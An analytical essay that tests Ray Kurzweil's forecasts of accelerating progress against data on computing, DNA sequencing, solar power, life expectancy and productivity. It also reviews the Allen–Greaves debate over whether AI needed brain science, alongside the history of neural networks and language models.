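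A failure to reject a hypothesis is weak support for it, since other hypotheses may fit the data equally well. The economist William Nordhaus had described the same history differently in *The Progress of Computing*. He estimated that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, sped up sharply around the war and then grew by nearly 50 per cent a year until 2002. Kurzweil's critics suspected such a one-off change, which would also lead a statistician to reject a plain exponential over the whole period. Nordhaus's growth rate, equivalent to doubling every 20 or 21 months, was also much closer to what followed than Kurzweil's curve was.

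In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting rules, none of them a double exponential, on past cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the early part of each record and checked its forecasts against the later part. Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles, did best. A general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind.

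The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20 per cent, and total production doubles every two years, costs fall by 20 per cent every two years. The laws' predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes. ITPro cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. With price-performance doubling every 2.1 years, costs fall about 22 per cent each time the total sold doubles. If the total began to double only every two years, price-performance would still double every 2.1 years under Moore's law, but would take about five and a half years to double under Wright's law. A forecaster who relies on Wright's law therefore has to predict demand as well.

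Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) worked out how quickly such forecasts become unreliable. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, they treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady drift, meaning that it falls by the same average amount each year plus or minus a random shock. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error is approximately

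K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks adding up. The second comes from having misjudged the average trend, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. They tested the approach on the records of 53 technologies, and the errors grew about as the full model predicted.

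The table applies the formula to a hypothetical technology whose price-performance doubles every 18 months, with 20 years of past data and K equal to 0.3. About two-thirds of forecasts should fall within the ranges shown.

| Years ahead | Typical error in price-performance | Typical error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 2.1 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | factor of 3.2 | 2.5 years |
| 20 | factor of 6.7 | 4.1 years |
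| 40 | factor of 27 | 7.1 years |

Legg's error by a factor of 2.3 over eleven years would be ordinary by this standard. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was 22 years old, counting from his 2001 essay, and the typical error at that distance is a factor of 7.7. A 77-fold miss is a little over two standard deviations, which should happen in about one forecast in thirty. The real shocks in computing may be larger than the invented ones, and Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, which widens the ranges. But the formula assumes that the average rate of improvement stays constant, while Kurzweil assumed that it would keep rising. He extended that assumption forty years ahead when he published the date of 2045.

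## Did progress accelerate outside computing?

Kurzweil expected his law to hold for DNA sequencing, solar power and medicine as well as for computing. Sequencing became cheaper almost as fast as he expected, though most of the drop in cost came within four years. Solar power grew quickly, but from a much lower starting point than he believed, and life expectancy hardly changed.

### The cost of a genome

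In 2010 Kurzweil wrote that his graphs were predictions, since he drew them to show that the trends would continue. In his trend for DNA sequencing, the cost per base pair halved every year. The official cost data come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracks costs at the sequencing centres it funds. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* (2026), which republishes the data, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022.

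The last official figure, for May 2022, is $525. Halving every year from $95 million would have brought the cost down to about $57, so Kurzweil's trend was too optimistic by a factor of nine. The actual cost halved about every 14 months on average, but the pace varied a great deal:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
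| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 32 months |

NHGRI's page on the data attributes the break to a change of machines. In January 2008 the centres switched from the Sanger method, used since the Human Genome Project, to "next-generation" machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. This looks very much like one of Kurzweil's handovers, but no similar one followed. A genome cost about $29,000 when he wrote his essay in October 2010. If the cost had halved every year after that, it would have been under $10 by May 2022. Instead, it has halved every two years since October 2010, which is the pace of Moore's law.

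DataHub estimates that Moore's law would have reduced the cost of DNA sequencing 100-fold between 2001 and 2022. But halving every two years over that period gives a reduction of about 1,300-fold. The actual reduction was about 140 times larger than that.

The series also leaves out some of a hospital's costs. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals and machines, but not the work of assembling the sequence, finding the variants in it and interpreting them. Since 2008, NHGRI has also assumed that the centres can use an existing human genome as a guide, which makes the job easier.

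The official figures end in 2022, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) still ended there in August 2026. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, claimed a cost of $200 per genome as of 2024. That would mean faster progress again, but Illumina's figure covers the chemicals and other consumables, so it isn't comparable with the official one.

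### Solar power

Kurzweil's solar forecasts all assumed that the amount of solar energy would keep doubling every two years. In 2008 he predicted that solar would meet all the world's energy needs in 20 years, according to Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*. In 2011 he told the journalist Lauren Feeney that solar supplied half a per cent of the world's energy and would reach 100 per cent in 16 years, or 20 allowing for rising demand. In 2016 he put solar at 2 per cent, "right on schedule", and 12 years from 100 per cent, according to Solar Power World's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts solar industry dominance*. These forecasts imply that solar would meet all the world's energy needs sometime between 2027 and 2031.

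Kurzweil was nearly right about the growth of solar power. According to the energy think tank Ember, the world generated about 65 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2011 and 2,131 in 2024. That is five doublings in 13 years, compared with the six and a half he expected. Econlib's *Kurzweil on Sol* (2008) doubted that solar could double every two years for two decades and said the world would be very lucky if it did. From 2008 to 2024, solar generation doubled every 2.1 years on average. The International Energy Agency was much further off than Kurzweil. In 2009 it expected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, but the world passed that in 2016.

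Kurzweil's 2011 trend implied that solar would supply 45 per cent of the world's energy by 2024. It supplied 7 per cent of electricity that year, but most energy use is not electrical. Its share of all energy was between 1 and 3 per cent, depending on how statisticians treat the heat wasted by fuel-burning power stations. The implied figure was therefore at least 15 times too high. Slower growth explains a factor of less than three. Most of the rest comes from Kurzweil's starting point of 0.5 per cent, because solar's actual share in 2011 was nearer 0.1 per cent.

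To rise from 3 per cent to 100 per cent by 2031, solar's share would have to double about five times in seven years, or once every 17 months. A share also cannot keep doubling until it reaches 100 per cent. Fortune's *Ray Kurzweil solar will dominate energy within 12 years* (2016) pointed out that six doublings from 2 per cent give 128 per cent, and called even 100 per cent extremely unlikely. Kurzweil answered in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil* that meeting all the world's needs would take only one part in 10,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This shows that sunlight is not the limit, but it leaves out storage for the night, new power lines, and the need to replace the cars, furnaces and power stations people already own.

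The cost of solar power has also fallen exponentially, but much more slowly than the cost of computing. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that electricity from new large solar farms became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2024, so its cost halved roughly every four years.

### Life expectancy

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. He called this "another one of those exponential trends". By 2010 he had changed his account of the past. He wrote that medical progress had been linear because it depended on accidental discoveries, and that it would become exponential now that medicine was an information technology.

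American life expectancy at birth was 78.7 years in 2011 and 79.0 in 2024, after a fall and recovery during the COVID-19 pandemic. If it had risen by a year every year, it would have reached about 92. Kurzweil has said that he means the years a living person has left, so life expectancy at 65 may be a fairer measure. That rose from 19.2 to 19.7 years over the same period. Global life expectancy rose faster, by about 0.3 years per year between 2000 and 2019, but much of this came from poorer countries reducing early deaths that richer countries already knew how to prevent.

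Even an exponential fall in death rates raises life expectancy only in a straight line. Among adults, the risk of dying rises by about 9 per cent with each year of age. To add one year to life expectancy, medicine has to give people of 65 the death rate that people of 64 used to have, and do the same at every other age. That means cutting all death rates by 8 or 9 per cent, and adding a year every year means repeating that cut every year. The American death rate, adjusted for the age of the population, fell by about 1.4 per cent a year from 2001 to 2011. Dividing 1.4 by 9 gives a gain of about 0.16 years per year, almost exactly what happened. Kurzweil's prediction required death rates to fall about six times as fast as they did.

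Cheap sequencing has not yet made medicine as a whole more productive, as measured by the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that this number had halved about every nine years since 1950, after inflation. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards because it runs opposite to Moore's law.

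A defender of the predictions could point to the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The information-processing part of the work had become very fast. The company then needed eleven months to manufacture the vaccine, test it on people and get it authorised by American regulators, which was exceptionally quick. Most drugs take years, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients get better.

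### The stagnation debate

Kurzweil chose all three fields himself. The economists who disagreed with one another in the early 2010s looked at the output of the whole economy, where slow progress in one field can offset fast progress in another.

Cowen thought America had used up its "low-hanging fruit", the easy gains from free land, from educating clever children who had not previously gone to high school or college, and from the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He admired the internet but thought much of its value was free enjoyment, which created few jobs and little revenue.

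Gordon's 2012 paper divided modern growth into three industrial revolutions, based first on steam, then on electricity and the combustion engine, and then on computers. By his account, the computer revolution had raised productivity growth for only about eight years, from 1996 to 2004. He asked readers to choose between giving up everything invented since 2002 and giving up running water and indoor toilets, and he expected most to keep the plumbing. He listed six "headwinds", including an ageing population and government debt, that would slow growth even if invention continued at its old pace.

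Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the gains were still to come. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), they compared computers with electric motors, which factories began installing in the 1890s. Many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. Productivity surged only in the 1920s, after a new generation of managers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work. Brynjolfsson later developed this idea into a "productivity J-curve" with the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. While firms retrain staff and redesign their operations around a new technology, the statistics count most of that effort as a cost but leave out the know-how it creates, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later.

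The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures how much American businesses outside farming produce per hour of work. Its figures, rounded, look like this:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973 to 1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995 to 2004 | 3% |
| 2004 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to autumn 2025 | 2% |

The last row uses data that the bureau published in January 2026. The figures for 2004 to 2019 fit Gordon's account well, since growth fell back to its old rate as soon as the computer boom ended. *Halfway to the Singularity* goes too far in claiming that in any two consecutive periods of equal length, growth was slower in the second. Growth in the nine years after 1995 was about twice as fast as in the nine years before, a temporary recovery that the essay itself mentions. Its longer comparison holds up better. Productivity rose by 112 per cent between 1950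 and 1984 but by only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019.

A predicted lag can't be disproved until someone says how long it will last. Brynjolfsson set a deadline by publicly betting Gordon that productivity growth would average more than 1.8 per cent a year over the 2020s. In late 2025 the average was about 2 per cent, which put him slightly ahead. The bet is a good way to settle their argument, but a win for Brynjolfsson would give little support to Kurzweil's prediction of accelerating progress, since US productivity grew much faster than 1.8 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s.

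In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that productivity gains were "reaching the steep part of the exponential curve", citing growth of 5.3 per cent in one quarter of 2000. He also wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate would go on doubling about every decade, and gave 3.5 per cent as the rate that the Federal Reserve then considered safe. Doubling that rate every ten years gives 7 per cent in 2010, 14 per cent in 2020 and about 20 per cent in 2025. The American economy has grown by a little over 2 per cent a year since 2000. A test that Econlib proposed in 2005 required output per person to grow more than fivefold by 2025, but it grew by about 30 per cent.

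### What the statistics leave out

Defenders of acceleration reply that the figures miss much of what technology provides. In 2001 Kurzweil cited an estimate by the economists Peter Klenow and Mark Bils that the quality of existing goods was improving by 1.5 per cent a year, while official statistics allowed for only 0.5 per cent. He was probably right that the statistics understate growth, but adding one percentage point to every row of the table doesn't change the pattern. The error could hide an acceleration only if it kept growing.

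Output statistics may have missed some progress after 2004, as people began to spend hours a day on search engines, maps and social networks that cost them nothing. These statistics mostly record what people pay, so a free map that replaces a $10 atlas can reduce measured output. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) tried to value such services by offering people money to give them up. They estimated that the median American would want about $17,500 a year to go without search engines.

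In 2017, Syverson tested whether free internet services could explain the slowdown. He calculated that if productivity had kept growing after 2004 as fast as it had in the previous decade, America would have been producing about $3 trillion more a year by the mid-2010s. Even the highest estimate he found for the uncounted value of the internet was less than a third of that. Productivity growth had also slowed in many other rich countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those where people used digital technology heavily.

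The figure of $17,500 is also hard to compare with the past. Output statistics never included the full benefit of running water or penicillin either, and people would presumably want a great deal of money to give those up. Anyone who adds the unmeasured benefits of the internet to recent growth should also add those of plumbing to earlier growth, and, as Gordon's point about toilets suggests, it isn't obvious that recent growth would then be faster.

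### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, first circulated in 2015), Nordhaus asked what the economy should look like if a singularity were approaching. He defined a singularity as a time when improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply, and argued that whether this happens depends mostly on how easily information can replace other things.

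Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model, when the price of computing falls relative to everything else, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else changes in proportion to

(relative price)^(1 − σ)

If the price of computing halves relative to everything else and σ is 1.5, the ratio of spending on computing to other spending rises by about 41 per cent, because people switch to computing by more than enough to offset the lower price. If the price keeps halving, computing eventually makes up almost the whole economy, and overall growth speeds up to match. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls by about 29 per cent with each halving. Computing then takes a shrinking share of spending, and slow improvement in haircuts, housing and nursing holds back average growth, so Kurzweil could be completely right about computers and still wrong about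 the economy.

On the consumers' side, Nordhaus found little sign that spending was moving towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. On the producers' side, he looked for six changes that his model predicts as machines take over from labour:

| What he measured | If a singularity were approaching | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | No |
| Share of income going to owners of capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |
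| Capital compared with output | Rises ever faster | No |
| Share of computers and software in all capital | Rises | Rising |
| Price of capital goods | Falls ever faster | No |
| Wages | Grow ever faster | No |

The row on wages reflects his model, in which workers get a shrinking share of an explosively growing economy but still become much richer. Two of the six measures were moving toward a singularity, but when he extended their trends, it was still at least several decades away. Capital's share of income has risen further since then. Labour's share of income in American business was about 54 per cent in late 2025, roughly ten points lower than in 2001. At that pace it would take about another 130 years to reach zero.

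These tests would probably give little early warning of a singularity, because one that began inside a few AI companies might hardly affect the national accounts until it was well under way. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that computing had not transformed the economy by the 2010s, but weaker evidence about whether it will by the 2040s.

### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) measured whether research gets harder as fields advance, a possibility that Kurzweil's equations leave out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* they started from a simple identity:

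growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity by dividing a field's growth rate by its number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If research productivity stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady exponential growth indefinitely.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) found that research productivity, the growth produced by a given amount of research, had fallen in almost every area it examined. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research on crop yields showed a similar decline. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed, so research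 productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate of decline, about 5 per cent a year, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate.

The growing number of people needed to improve chips weakens the law of accelerating returns as an explanation, even where its curves were right. Chipmakers had far better tools in 2014 than in 1971, but they needed 18 times as many people to keep up the same rate of progress. The trend held because companies hired faster than the problems got harder, which no company or country can do indefinitely with human researchers.

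One objection is that the method assumes its conclusion. It treats a constant percentage gain as the natural product of constant research effort, but the natural product may be a constant absolute gain, such as a fixed number of extra bushels per acre each year. Measured that way, research productivity has fallen much less. This still doesn't support the claim of general acceleration. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that the efficiency with which economies use labour and capital grows by roughly equal amounts each year, which is slower than any exponential growth.

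Defenders have a better reply, which accepts the finding but disputes how fast the number of researchers can grow. If AI can do research, that number no longer depends on how many people a country can educate. It could grow as fast as the supply of chips, which doubles in much less than 13 years. Growth could then accelerate even as ideas became harder to find, provided that machines could do nearly all of the work. If people still had to run the clinical trials or build the factories, those steps would limit the pace, as they did for Moderna.

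## Did AI have to wait for an understanding of the brain?

In October 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that ideas about the mind, in particular, were getting harder to find, and that AI could not get very far without them. Kurzweil replied there a week later. He disagreed with them about how fast brain science would move, but both sides expected AI to depend heavily on it. The AI that engineers went on to build made very little use of brain science.

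### The case for a long wait

Allen had founded an institute for brain science in 2003, and he set up another for AI a few years after the exchange. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a former IBM executive, called the article the most thoughtful counter-argument to Kurzweil he had seen. It rests on four premises:

1. A singularity by 2045 needs much smarter software as well as faster hardware.
2. Nobody can write that software without first understanding human cognition.
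3. Understanding of the brain gets harder to extend as it deepens, so it will not grow exponentially.
4. AI research that does not copy the brain also needs basic discoveries, which do not arrive on schedule.

Allen and Greaves concluded that at the end of the century people would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

*The Singularity Isn't Near* bases most of its argument on the need for a "prior scientific understanding" of cognition, a phrase that the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) also highlights. This requirement rules out building the machine now and working out why it thinks later. Allen and Greaves did not believe a detailed brain scan would remove the need for this understanding. In a comparison reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let anyone simulate its flight without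 knowing how the parts work together.

They called the growing difficulty of brain science the "complexity brake", which AI Impacts misspells as "break". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example: the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

Biologists published the wiring of a small roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but a quarter of a century later the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that nobody yet understood how the worm "thinks". Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, cited Koch in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* (2012) and concluded that AI was centuries away from matching people.

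Allen and Greaves thought AI research had worked backwards. Children learn about the world in general and then add specialised knowledge, while researchers had built narrow expert programs and tried to combine them. A program for medical diagnosis might contain detailed knowledge of the body and still be unable to infer that a tightrope walker has good balance. They thought overcoming this limitation would take many more discoveries, including new theories of Nobel quality.

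Some readers saw the weak point in Allen's argument at once. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that people can model a system without understanding it, though he was thinking of brain scans. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* complained that Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence.

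### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, began by saying that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was playing on. His argument, including what he added in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), has five premises:

1. Software improves at least as fast as hardware.
2. The genome is too small to describe every connection in the brain, so the brain must consist largely of repeated parts.
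3. Scientists therefore only need to understand the basic parts and how they learn.
4. Progress towards that understanding is exponential.
5. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz game *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, shows that machines can already acquire broad knowledge by reading.

His evidence on software came from a report by President Obama's science advisers. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The speedup is impressive but only partly answers Allen and Greaves, because a faster method for a problem people can already solve is different from a program that does something new.

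The human genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3.2 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, half of them concerned with the brain. He put the number of connections in the brain at about 10^14. Storing even one byte for each would take four million times those 25 million bytes. Matt Ridley, a science writer who reviewed the 2012 book, found this argument persuasive.

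The genome shows that the brain has a short description, but a short description can be very hard to find or follow. The genome also produces a brain only inside a growing embryo, where cells and proteins interact in ways biologists can't yet calculate.

The biologist PZ Myers had already disputed the inference that the brain is simple because its parts repeat, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He agreed that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, repeats similar elements, but said that each neuron is also unique and that the differences matter. Koch objected in a review of the 2012 book that the brain's parts are not identical Lego blocks, according to Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*. At Google, which Kurzweil was about to join, Dean, Corrado and Shlens treated the idea of a single cortical algorithm as an open question in *Three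 Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012).

Watson supported Kurzweil's case less than he suggested. In designing Watson, IBM Research (2010) assumed that large hand-crafted models would be too slow, narrow and brittle, and that no single algorithm would be good enough, so Watson combined many algorithms and learned how much weight to give each one. Kurzweil was right that Watson got its knowledge from documents, but Allen's complaint that this knowledge was brittle and tied to one domain was also fair. IBM spent years trying to turn Watson into a medical adviser and sold most of that business in 2022.

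### Three routes that people expected

Kurzweil's own plan copied what he took to be the design of the cortex. In *How to Make a Mind* (Kurzweil, 2013), an excerpt from his book, he put the number of pattern recognisers in the human cortex at 300 million, down from the figure of about a billion he gave in 2010. In his account, low-level recognisers respond to the strokes of a letter, higher ones to whole letters, and still higher ones to words. Signals also travel downwards, so someone who has read "APPL" expects an E.

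To build this he chose hierarchical hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model represents a sequence, such as the sounds in a sentence, as the output of an unseen process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, where each state tends to produce certain sounds. He had used these models successfully in speech recognition and had a lower opinion of neural networks. In a New Yorker review quoted by *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'* (2012), the psychologist Gary Marcus said that Kurzweil had reverse-engineered his own companies' software instead of the brain.

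Kurzweil's plan for educating the machine has held up better. The machine would read billions of Web pages, going through the same documents repeatedly and mastering about one conceptual level each time. In 2014 he told the Guardian, as quoted by Slashdot, that his aim at Google was to have a computer read tens of billions of pages.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, wanted to simulate the brain down to the electrical behaviour of individual cells. In July 2009 he told a TED audience that his team could build a human brain within ten years. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project in 2013 for a decade of funding. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014, many because they thought a full simulation was premature, and the project soon replaced its leadership. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram et al., 2015) described a simulation of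 about 31,000 rat neurons, roughly one three-millionth of the number in a human brain. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with about nine million neurons. The simulation is useful for studying disease, but it cannot answer questions.

Legg paid close attention to neuroscience but did not want to wait for it. He thought researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and he treated this as a hint about which designs would work. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack" and doubted that the people studying it would help AI much for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would instead produce something to fill the cortex's role. He named several candidates, including deep belief networks, which are neural networks that learn one layer at a time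 to generate data like their training examples.

Those candidates mostly fell out of use. But Legg described the general type as a "hierarchical temporal generative model", meaning one with many layers that processes sequences and can produce new ones. That description fits language models quite well, the first widely noticed examples of which appeared in 2018 and 2019. Language models may not do everything the cortex does, but Legg came closer than Kurzweil or Markram to describing what engineers would build.

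### What worked instead

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers show it an example, measure its error E, and change each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and ∂E/∂w is how fast the error changes as the weight changes. Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, calculates this slope for all the weights in one pass from the output back to the input. The designers of every system below understood this procedure completely but had much less idea of what the weights would end up doing.

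In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described a network they had trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's contest, the right label was missing from its top five guesses 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. They knew that scanning a picture with the same small filters everywhere would reduce the number of weights, but they could not say why a network with 60 million weights learned to recognise new pictures instead of just memorising the old ones. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made this harder to explain by showing that such networks can memorise a training set even when the labels are random.

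**The transformer, 2017.** Ashish Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wanted a translation system that could process all the words of a sentence at once, which suits modern chips. In their design each word collects information from the others. The share that word i takes from word j is proportional to

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where q and k are lists of d numbers that the network learns to calculate for each word, roughly what a word is looking for and what it has to offer. In "the plumber left because he had finished", the network can learn to make "he" draw heavily on "plumber". The designers justified all this by speed and the quality of the translations, and did not appeal to the brain.

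**Language models, 2020.** *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Tom Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a transformer that learned to predict the next piece of text by training on about 300 billion pieces. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. It got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, although nobody had programmed it to add. The developers expected a bigger model to predict text better, but they had to test it to find out what else it could do.

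**Feedback and reasoning, 2022 to 2025.** A model trained to continue text does not necessarily answer questions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues had people rank a model's answers, then trained the model to produce the kind those people preferred. Later developers rewarded correct solutions to problems that a computer can check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training alone raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 16 to 71 per cent. The model also began writing longer solutions and going back over its own steps, which the developers had not programmed it to do.

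Engineers found many smaller improvements by trial and error. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested several versions of one component in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). He did not explain why the best ones worked, and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Many later language models use one of these versions.

### Which premises held up?

Allen and Greaves wrote that AI needed better software and that running existing software faster would not be enough. They were partly right, but running old software faster achieved a great deal in the case of the network that won in 2012. It was a larger version of a design from 1989, with some useful changes, running on far better hardware and trained on far more pictures.

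They claimed that understanding must come first, but nothing AI has achieved since has required it. Their own comparison with birds helps explain why. An engineer who wants to simulate a particular bird needs to know how its parts work together, but one who only wants to fly can build something else. Early aircraft designers had wind tunnel measurements of lift and drag. The designers of language models had less theory to guide them, and relied on a measure of error and a way to reduce it.

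The complexity brake describes brain science fairly well. In April 2025 the MICrONS project, which included Allen's institute, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about half a billion connections, but neuroscientists still don't agree on what the cortex computes. Koch wrote in his review that data about the brain grow exponentially while understanding grows more slowly than linearly, though neither he nor Allen offered a measure of understanding. Kurzweil claimed the opposite, that models would follow closely behind the data, and his claim has held up less well.

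Allen and Greaves were half right about the discoveries that AI needed. Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield did win a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, but they had done that work in the 1980s. Allen and Greaves also warned that breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted, a remark quoted in the map of their argument on the website *Existential risk from AI*. The warning applies to predictions of slow progress too, since the image-recognition result came less than a year after their article.

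Kurzweil's claim about software was broadly right, and he was right to be interested in machines that learn by reading. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 11 trillion words. At 500 words a page, that is 22 billion pages, surprisingly close to his 2014 target.

Kurzweil argued from the genome that a short design with many repeated parts can produce something very complicated, and this fits language models better than it fits the brain. Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines a small language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. The trained weights take up roughly 500 million bytes, thousands of times more than the code. The model's layers all have the same design and differ only in what they have learned. But Kurzweil expected the software by 2029 because he thought it would come from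 understanding the cortex, and engineers did not get this design that way. Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, his reason for predicting that date will have been largely wrong.

### What AI borrowed from the brain

Neural networks came partly from brain science, as a defender of Allen and Greaves could point out. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified mathematical neuron in 1943. The filters used in image recognition go back to experiments on cats' vision by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel around 1960. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Demis Hassabis and colleagues, 2017) gives later examples, including a game-playing program that replayed its past experiences, much as the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, seems to.

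All but the last of these borrowings were decades old by 2011, and they fall far short of the understanding of "every facet" of the brain that Allen and Greaves required. Some ideas also passed from AI to neuroscience. Computer scientists drew on animal psychology to develop the method of learning from reward that Legg admired, and neuroscientists recognised it in the brain's dopamine signals in the 1990s. Backpropagation seems biologically unlikely, as Francis Crick complained in 1989, because real neurons have no obvious way to send precise error signals backwards.

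A recent case shows how hard it is to attribute progress in AI to ideas from the brain. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Guan Wang and colleagues, 2025) described a tiny network with a fast part and a slow part, inspired by the brain's different rhythms. The network scored 40 per cent on a set of coloured-grid puzzles, beating some much larger language models. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle test, found in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in the same set-up. Most of the benefit came from refining each answer repeatedly.

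### Do these systems understand anything?

Another defence is that today's systems still lack what Allen and Greaves meant by intelligence. Oren Etzioni, who ran Allen's AI institute, adopted Allen's view that truly intelligent computers have to understand. He told The New York Times that he did not want a computer doctor that recommended removing a kidney but could not explain why.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) looked for the steps inside one of the company's models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity representing Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This looks like a simple inference, not a memorised reply. But when the model added 36 and 59, it combined a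 rough estimate with an exact calculation of the last digit, and when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Etzioni's worry about the kidney still applies, because a fluent explanation may not be the real one. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) give the sceptics better evidence. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' paths very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed from sample to sample. It had learned to predict the paths without learning Newton's physics. But the model was small and trained only on orbits, so the result may not apply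 to large language models. In *Does AI Already Have Human-Level Intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models already count as generally intelligent by the standards we apply to one another.

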